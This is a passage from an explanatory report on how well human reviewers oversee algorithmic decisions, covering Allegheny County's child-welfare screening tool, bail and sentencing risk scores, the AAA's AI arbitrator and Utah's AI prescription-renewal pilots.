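The tool is an older statistical model. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says the tool weighs more than 100 factors for each child, using records from 21 sources. These include earlier child protection reports, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings. The first version made two predictions: whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within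 two years if it didn't. The tool converted each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the report. A second version replaced the first in late 2018 and dropped the prediction about new reports.

The first version of the tool was only moderately accurate. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who didn't, it rated the first child as higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the county had reason to want help, because before the tool, staff had declined to investigate about one in four of the children whom the model would have put in the highest-risk group. They had also investigated 48% of those it would have put in the lowest-risk group, and only 1% of those investigations led to foster care within two years.

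The score is usually only advice. But if a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The label makes following the tool easier than overriding it, much like the plan that Michigan considered for its fraud examiners.

### What staff did with faulty scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 reports that staff were free to decide on. The fault had made some database queries return zero, so the model could miss part of a family's history. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the scores staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were many points off.

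Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had found families who needed help, rather than just working out what the score should have been.

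Staff were less good at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had labelled by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of the mistaken labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

The same figures show that most overrides were probably not corrections of the fault. Staff overrode 34 of every 100 mandatory labels. At least half of those overrides could be corrections only if about 40 of the 100 labels were mistaken, which is unlikely because most scores were right or nearly right. Staff may still have done more good than harm, because a family can deserve a high score and not need an investigation, for example if the caller described nothing serious or the county investigated them last month.

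A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child. Staff could spot the fault's effects because the correct history was still in the records. They would have found it much harder to notice if the model gave too much weight to, say, an old arrest.

The recalculation may also make the staff's judgment look better than it was. Some scores changed because the county had since updated its information about the adults involved. If investigating a family led to some of those updates, a few of the original scores may look too low only because staff investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates mattered less than the faulty queries.

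Staff took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

### The racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool rated high-risk. Under that policy, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. Both gaps shrank slightly, but the main finding held. The table uses the corrected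 data, and its last two rows are hypothetical:

| Who would be investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those staff chose before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Those staff chose with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Only those labelled mandatory | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The staff reduced the racial disparity compared with either policy, but how much credit they deserve depends on which policy is used for comparison. Investigating everyone rated high-risk would mean investigating 58% of all children, more than the staff did. The stricter policy in the last row has a smaller gap in percentage points, but under it a Black child would be 56% more likely than a white child to be investigated, compared with 16% when staff decided.

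They did this partly by discounting old information. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to the child's current situation.

The county credits the tool as well as the staff. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Rittenhouse (2026) also found that the tool reduced disparities in both investigations and removals from home. These findings can be reconciled with the table, where the gap barely changes after the tool arrives. The score may have led staff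 to treat Black and white children with similar scores more alike. But Black children get high scores more often, so shifting investigations towards high scores would widen the overall gap again.

It is much less clear whether staff decided more accurately than the score would have. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, but in the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate. They also doubt this measure of accuracy, because an investigation can lead to the foster care placement that the model is meant to predict. Staff were also not trying to predict placements.

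### Two randomised trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar score in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for only about half of the families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

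The researchers then checked hospital records across the state. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or roughly 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, and the equivalent probability was 4.6%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

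The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they did not achieve this result by following the score. But they chose different families, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think that because the score summed up the family's history, the workers could concentrate on what was happening now.

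In the trial, teams with the score did slightly better than the researchers estimated the algorithm would have done alone, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so the trial does not show that people decide better than a machine alone. The researchers had to estimate the algorithm's results because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, which meant they could not let the algorithm decide.

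The algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it used the family's history but not the new allegation. A current AI model could also read the notes of the call, which would remove some of the workers' advantage, though the workers might still know things that nobody had written down.

In another trial, supervisors in Northampton County received a score for a random share of 4,752 child referrals. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that the scores led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike in Colorado, the score seems to have changed decisions in line with predicted risk. Both trials support giving people a score, but neither tested having people check decisions a machine has already made.

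### Catching an error or ignoring the score

Workers who make up their own minds will often "correct" a faulty score without noticing the fault. Wildeman (2026) studied this in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they discounted it, saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it.

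This may partly explain the Pittsburgh results. Staff corrected scores that were too low most clearly when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, the kind of score that Wildeman's caseworkers disregarded. If staff decided those cases from the records, an error in the score would hardly have affected their decisions. Deciding this way still protects families from faulty software, but it also means staff will disregard accurate scores.

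University admissions officers were similarly independent. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. The two models ranked more than 70% of applicants in different tenths from each other. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officer would see. A more favourable score barely affected the applicant's chance of admission. The officers weren't rubber-stamping the scores, but the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a bad one, because neither model was worse than the other.

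Other experiments are less reassuring. Lee and colleagues cite one by Sele and Chugunova, which found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. They also cite a laboratory finding by Green and Chen that a risk score can make people give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A social worker might then reject a score that looks wrong but still become more inclined to investigate everyone, and this would not show up as a failure to catch errors.

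### Conditions that helped the reviewers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements from earlier research. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Pittsburgh's call workers met these requirements unusually well.

Most importantly, the screeners had information that the displayed score lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could open the records where the software had wrongly found nothing. Lee and colleagues mention a similar pattern at Georgia State University, where about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions seem to have relied on information from outside the university's algorithm.

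The workers also had time to consider each report. The county received 15,768 reports in 2017 and had 23 call-worker positions in 2019, or roughly three reports per position each working day. By contrast, Faas and colleagues gave their participants 20 minutes to check an AI model's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An organisation that can't give reviewers enough time for every case would do better to tell them which cases to spend their time on.

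Staff authority also mattered, although the county restricted it. Staff could decline to investigate a report labelled mandatory if a supervisor agreed, and they did so about a third of the time. Some of Poland's employment advisers had less freedom.

Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. The staff in De-Arteaga's study had learned to screen calls before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced child abuse hotline screeners followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without it. As the senior workers leave, the county could lose some of its ability to catch errors even if its rules stay the same. One remedy would be to have new staff decide before they see the score. The Colorado teams did something similar by reading the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the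 score.

Feedback was the weakest part of the arrangement. Staff apparently worked around the faulty scores one family at a time without realising that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but add that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. The county now lets workers report scores that seem wrong, and managers review monthly reports on the tool's performance.

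### Objections to scoring families

Some critics object to the scores even when a careful person makes the decision. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, fear that the tool discriminated against them after their baby daughter went into foster care, the Associated Press reported. A complaint on their behalf to the US Justice Department alleged unlawful disability discrimination, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

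The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group analysed the tool and criticised several design choices. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, they objected that the county collects too much data, treats people as risky by association, and offers no way to amend past data. Because the tool uses behavioural health records, its inputs often include a parent's disability status.

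According to WESA (2023), critics also worry that the data comes largely from poor people. The county's records cover publicly funded mental health treatment, so a parent who pays a private therapist probably doesn't appear in them, while a poorer parent who gets the same help through a public program does. If that record raises the score, the poorer parent has a reason to avoid treatment.

The county replies that information related to disabilities helps predict outcomes. It told the Associated Press that parents with disabilities "may also have a need for additional supports and services", as quoted in Reason's *Child Welfare Algorithm May Unfairly Target Disabled Parents, Complaints to DOJ Allege*. It also stresses that people decide whether to investigate and that only a judge can place a child in foster care. The tool does not use race directly, though the county accepts that some of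 the factors it does use, such as criminal history, may correlate with race.

Predictive power doesn't fully answer the objection. A disability might predict foster care because the child is in more danger, or because officials and judges treat disabled parents more harshly, and no one can tell which from placement records alone. The county therefore also compared scores with hospital records. Only 0.65% of children with the highest score went to hospital for self-harm or attempted suicide, but that was 21 times the rate among children with the lowest score, which suggests the score measures more than the attitudes of officials and judges.

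Human review offers limited protection against this kind of unfairness. A worker can disregard an old diagnosis she sees in the file, but the tool gives her only a number, so she can't tell how many points the diagnosis added. But abolishing the score would not remove the diagnosis from the records, which staff were required to search before the tool existed.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Justice Department had been scrutinising the tool. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department, according to Beaver County Radio. The county still uses the tool and has helped other places that are considering one, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. FREOPP, a think tank, notes that the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on how such models could improve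 children's safety.

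## Bail, sentencing and arbitration

Judges in many American courts see risk scores much like the ones Pittsburgh's call workers see, and they also make the final decision. But a judge can lock someone up, and usually hears from that person first. In private arbitration, where companies settle disputes outside the courts, an AI model now drafts the whole decision and a human arbitrator checks it.

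### What a score predicts and what a court decides

A court risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or to face a new arrest or conviction. Most of the tools in use are older statistical models, according to *Man and Machine*, a survey of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for instance, adds up points for age and criminal history. Pretrial tools score 64% to 73% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The first version of Pittsburgh's tool scored about 70% on the same measure.

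These predictions suit bail better than sentencing. In the places researchers have studied most closely, bail judges must by law consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. A sentence also has to punish and deter, and a score can't measure how much punishment someone deserves.

The best-known case on this problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether to imprison anyone. The judge still cited them, along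 with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that it judged him by what other people had done. He could, however, check the report's 21 answers about his record, and the judge saw the same report. The court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can score high for violence without having committed a violent offence.

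The court therefore allowed judges to consider a score as one factor among several. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain what else supports the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply. ProPublica quoted the law professor Christopher Slobogin as saying that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. In a close case, any factor the judge gives weight to can change the sentence. The trial judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check that.

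A score can also treat two groups differently even if its predictions are equally reliable for both. For example, a tool might sort defendants from two neighbourhoods into a low-risk category, in which 10% reoffend, and a high-risk category, in which 50% do, with the same rates in both neighbourhoods. If 20% of all defendants reoffend in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, the tool has to rate 25% of defendants as high-risk in the first and 75% in the second. Among people who would not reoffend, it then wrongly labels 16% as high-risk in the first neighbourhood and 62.5% in the second.

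Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups being compared reoffend at the same rate. Replacing the tool with a judge does not remove the conflict, because the same limit applies to a judge who sorts people by risk. Reoffending rates are also uncertain, since they are usually based on arrests or convictions, which depend partly on how heavily an area is policed.

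### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers can't easily tell whether judges or algorithms decide better, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free. They can look up what happened when a judge released someone whom an algorithm would have jailed, but they have no outcome to check when the judge jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse, as D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something that the records omit.

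Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, use differences between judges to address the lack of data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100. The researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants behaved, so they can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If 12 of the algorithm's 80 miss court or reoffend and 15 of the strict judge's do, the algorithm chose better. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how they would have behaved.

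According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the machine-learning model could have cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% in simulations, or alternatively cut detention by up to 41.9%. No court has let the model decide. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also paid too much attention to the current charge, so high-risk people often went free if the charge was minor.

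Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the behaviour of people released by different judges to estimate how everyone below a given risk score would have behaved if free. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people isn't necessarily misjudging the risk.

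On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study covered 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

The better judges used the recorded facts much as their colleagues did, but seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Pittsburgh's call workers did well partly because they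 knew things the score left out, but extra information made most of these judges' decisions worse.

A court could let only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. The best judges resembled the others in politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would need to compare many of each judge's past decisions with what happened afterwards.

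### The trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in working courts took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judicial officers called commissioners saw the PSA's scores and recommendation at a random half of first hearings. They decided whether each person could go free on a signature or had to post cash bail.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signature with the PSA and 58% without it. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% of the others went on to new criminal activity, a difference that chance could easily explain. The PSA also had no measurable effect on missed court dates, days in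 jail or racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA was poor at separating riskier people from safer ones in Dane County, and cash bail may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but behave if they had to pay. If so, even a perfect score could have improved behaviour in only about 5% of cases.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used 1,891 of the trial's cases to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Random assignment meant the researchers didn't have to guess how people required to post bail would have behaved without it. Two randomly assigned groups of equal size should contain about the same unknown number of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If commissioners released 600 such people on a signature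 in one group and 620 in the other, they demanded needless bail from about 20 fewer people in the second. By this method, the PSA made no measurable difference to accuracy.

The PSA never decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The uncertain cases are those in which the commissioner demanded cash but the PSA would have released the person, about 9% of the hearings without a score. The range covers every possibility from none of these people misbehaving if released to all of them doing so. Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have demanded needless bail more often than the commissioners did. It was not clearly better or worse at avoiding the release of people who went on to misbehave.

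Whether to prefer the commissioners' decisions or the PSA's recommendations therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculate that, for missed court dates, the evidence favours the commissioners if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then doesn't appear. For violent crime, it favours them if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that ends in violence. Below those values the comparison is inconclusive, and none of the weightings tested favoured the PSA.

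### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the algorithms differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, while Dane County used a simple points system, the PSA. The PSA was also harsher than the commissioners it advised. In the hearings without a score, commissioners required cash bail in 25% of cases, while the PSA would have recommended it in 36%. A harsher rule will recommend needless bail more often, even if it ranks people by risk very well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

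A county could reduce needless bail by moving the PSA's cut-off, without building a new model. But more of the people it released would then miss court or reoffend, and no prediction can determine how many missed court dates and new offences are worth accepting to keep one more person out of jail. At present each judge applies a private cut-off, but elected officials could set one openly.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and they see little sign that judges rely on them too much. A high rate of agreement with a score can be misleading as a measure of reliance. In Dane County, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 76% of the time when the commissioner could see it, and 70% of the time when the commissioner couldn't.

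Recommendations can affect close cases more than averages suggest. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in these cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime.

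### An AI that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs one of the closest existing arrangements to an AI judge with a human checking the result. In November 2025 it made its "AI arbitrator" available for construction disputes between two parties that rely on documents alone, as the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced. Developers trained the system on the AAA's past construction awards, and experts helped refine it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

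1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator trained to review such drafts revises the award if necessary and issues it.

The parties never see the draft award, but the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says they can edit the AI's analysis of the case before the arbitrator evaluates it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that limiting the AI to documents-only cases excludes any that depend on a witness's credibility.

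The arbitrator has to sign the award before it takes effect, and neither company has to pay until then. Letting the parties check the summaries is a strength, because each knows the dispute well and could lose money if something is left out. But only the arbitrator can catch a mistake that first appears in the draft award, such as a miscalculated sum, and American courts overturn arbitration awards only on very narrow grounds.

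Early tests suggested that cases would finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, according to the AAA. These figures don't show whether the awards were right, or how often the arbitrator changed the draft. An arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft may find it harder to imagine a different result. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments. When the AI was wrong, people who reached their own view before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who saw the assessment first.

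In a random sample of cases, the AAA could require arbitrators to decide before seeing the machine's answer, as Pittsburgh's new staff could do. This would use up some of the savings, but the AAA would learn how often the machine's draft changes the arbitrator's mind and whether the change is for the better.

Because both parties must consent, AI arbitration is much easier to defend than a machine judge in a criminal court. Two building firms can decide that a cheaper award is worth the risk, and either can insist on ordinary arbitration instead. A defendant who had to wait another week in jail to see a human judge could hardly consent freely to a machine.

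### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an AI model released in 2024, to act as a Dane County judge. They gave it twelve facts about each person and told it to weigh needless detention against the risks of release. It imposed needless bail substantially more often than the commissioners did and was less accurate overall. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Llama 3 also did not have the file or anything said at the hearing.

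Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested legal reasoning instead of prediction in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. GPT-4o followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges were influenced by sympathy and much less by precedent. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written will prefer the model's behaviour, but the result also suggests that a model may not show mercy unless its designers decide it should.

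Even a model that only imitates judges may improve on them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, and following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. This is probably because the model learned what judges usually do and left out their reactions to irrelevant details. The AAA's system, trained on past awards, might benefit in the same way. But it would also learn any mistake that most arbitrators make, and a contract dispute has no later event, like a missed court date, that would reveal the mistake.

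### Consistency and written reasons

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. Courts have plenty of it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. A defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge is on duty, and a machine that applies the same rule to everyone would remove that luck.

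The book uses a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the spread of judgments around their average. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is five years, and half the judges give three years while the other half give seven. Their bias is zero and their noise is two years, so their average squared error is 4. A machine that always gives six years has a bias of one year and no noise, so its average squared error is 1. The machine is much better by this measure, but every sentence it gives is a year too long, and the total time people spend in prison rises by 20%.

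Consistency is therefore valuable only if somebody also checks the average. Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone it billed. But a consistent mistake is easier to find and fix. A court could correct the six-year machine with a single change, but would have to persuade each judge separately. The formula also requires a right answer, which sentencing often lacks. Without one, a study can show that judges disagree but not which of them is wrong.

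*Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes a test that avoids this problem by judging an AI on the opinions it writes. If expert evaluators find them as persuasive as those of good human judges, Volokh argues, we should accept the AI as a judge, whatever goes on inside it. Appeal courts already work mainly from written reasons.

A persuasive opinion isn't necessarily correct. Current AI models could probably write a convincing opinion for either side of many disputes. If evaluators found both equally persuasive, they couldn't tell from the writing which side should win. A stricter test would be to give the AI the same case several times, with irrelevant details changed, and check that it reached the same result. Volokh's test also doesn't suit bail, where judges often decide in minutes and write little.

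### Mercy and a hearing

The hearing that supporters of human decisions want can bring out facts that the record gets wrong or leaves out. In *Gardner v. Florida*, which the Wisconsin court discusses in *Loomis*, the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on information the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain". The bail research also supports this, since the best judges paid attention to things like mental health that a criminal record may not mention.

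That is a strong argument for hearing people before deciding their cases, but a weaker one for requiring a human to do the listening. A current AI model can ask a defendant questions and take the answers into account, and it might be able to spend more time on each defendant than a judge with a heavy caseload.

Mercy is harder to hand over to an AI, because a judge who lets someone off lightly makes an exception and takes responsibility for it. But mercy varies with the judge and may not reach everyone equally. In Virginia, judges often departed from a sentencing algorithm's advice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. A court could let judges reduce a machine's proposed sentence but never increase it. This would prevent judges from adding punishment out of prejudice, though some defendants would still get more mercy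 than others.

Answerability doesn't always improve decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their usual behavior. Missed court dates and new crimes barely changed. The judges were probably trying to avoid a headline about someone they had released. Appeals and written reasons make a judge answerable without the pressure of an election, and a court could apply both to a machine's decisions as long as a named official had to defend those decisions.

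### How fair people find a machine judge

Experiments on public attitudes give mixed results. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* summarises one by Chen and colleagues, in which participants rated the procedure as fairer with a human judge than with a robot judge in a consumer arbitration, a bail decision and a sentencing. But 958 Dutch participants in another experiment rated automated decisions on important judicial matters as more useful than those of human experts. These findings are compatible, because people may expect a machine to be useful and still feel that it treats them unfairly.

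Chen's team also found that the gap in perceived fairness narrowed if the robot judge held a hearing or gave reasons that people could understand. Much of the objection may be to machines that decide without listening or explaining. But participants in these experiments were imagining somebody else's case, and might feel differently about their own. Companies whose construction disputes qualify for the AI arbitrator now have to decide whether to use it, with their own money at stake. The share that accept it, and especially the share that use it again after losing, would be better evidence of whether people trust the arrangement.

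## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

In the construction cases, a human arbitrator has to sign every award the AI drafts. Utah has approved medical pilots in which the human signature is meant to be temporary. Doctors first approve each prescription an AI proposes. If the results are good enough, the AI sends prescriptions to pharmacies itself and doctors check them afterwards, first all of them and later only a sample. It is hard to decide how much evidence the state needs before doctors stop approving each prescription in advance.

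### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The first pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah used a "regulatory sandbox", in which its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses doctors agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months.

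Doctronic's system uses AI models that hold a conversation, unlike the fixed rules in Michigan and at Cigna. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
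2. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

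The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 medicines, including contraceptives, blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but not controlled substances. The system must hand over a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician.

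For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third phase, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the score the AI needs to advance to the next phase.

Utah has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance.

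Another pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines, does require a minimum rate of agreement with doctors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

### The first five months

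Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

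The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and that phase originally covered 250 patients, so the results may well be based on a couple of hundred cases.

The doctors also thought that 31% of the cases the AI referred to them could have gone through without their review. So out of 100 requests, the AI approved 72, and the first doctor questioned six or seven of those. It referred the other 28 to the doctors, who thought about nine of them didn't need review. On those figures, the AI and the first doctor agreed in about 85 cases. The doctors would have approved roughly as many requests as the AI did, but not all the same ones.

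The 97% figure is generous because second doctors reviewed only the disputed cases, not the 91% that the first doctors had approved. If the second doctors had reviewed every case and also approved 91 of every 100 recommendations, they would have approved 85 of those 91, in addition to the six of nine disputed ones they did approve. Of every 100 recommendations, 85 would then have had approval from both doctors, 12 from only one, and three from neither.

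Under that assumption, the two doctors would agree with each other 88% of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

The disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. But outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The state has started an independent evaluation.

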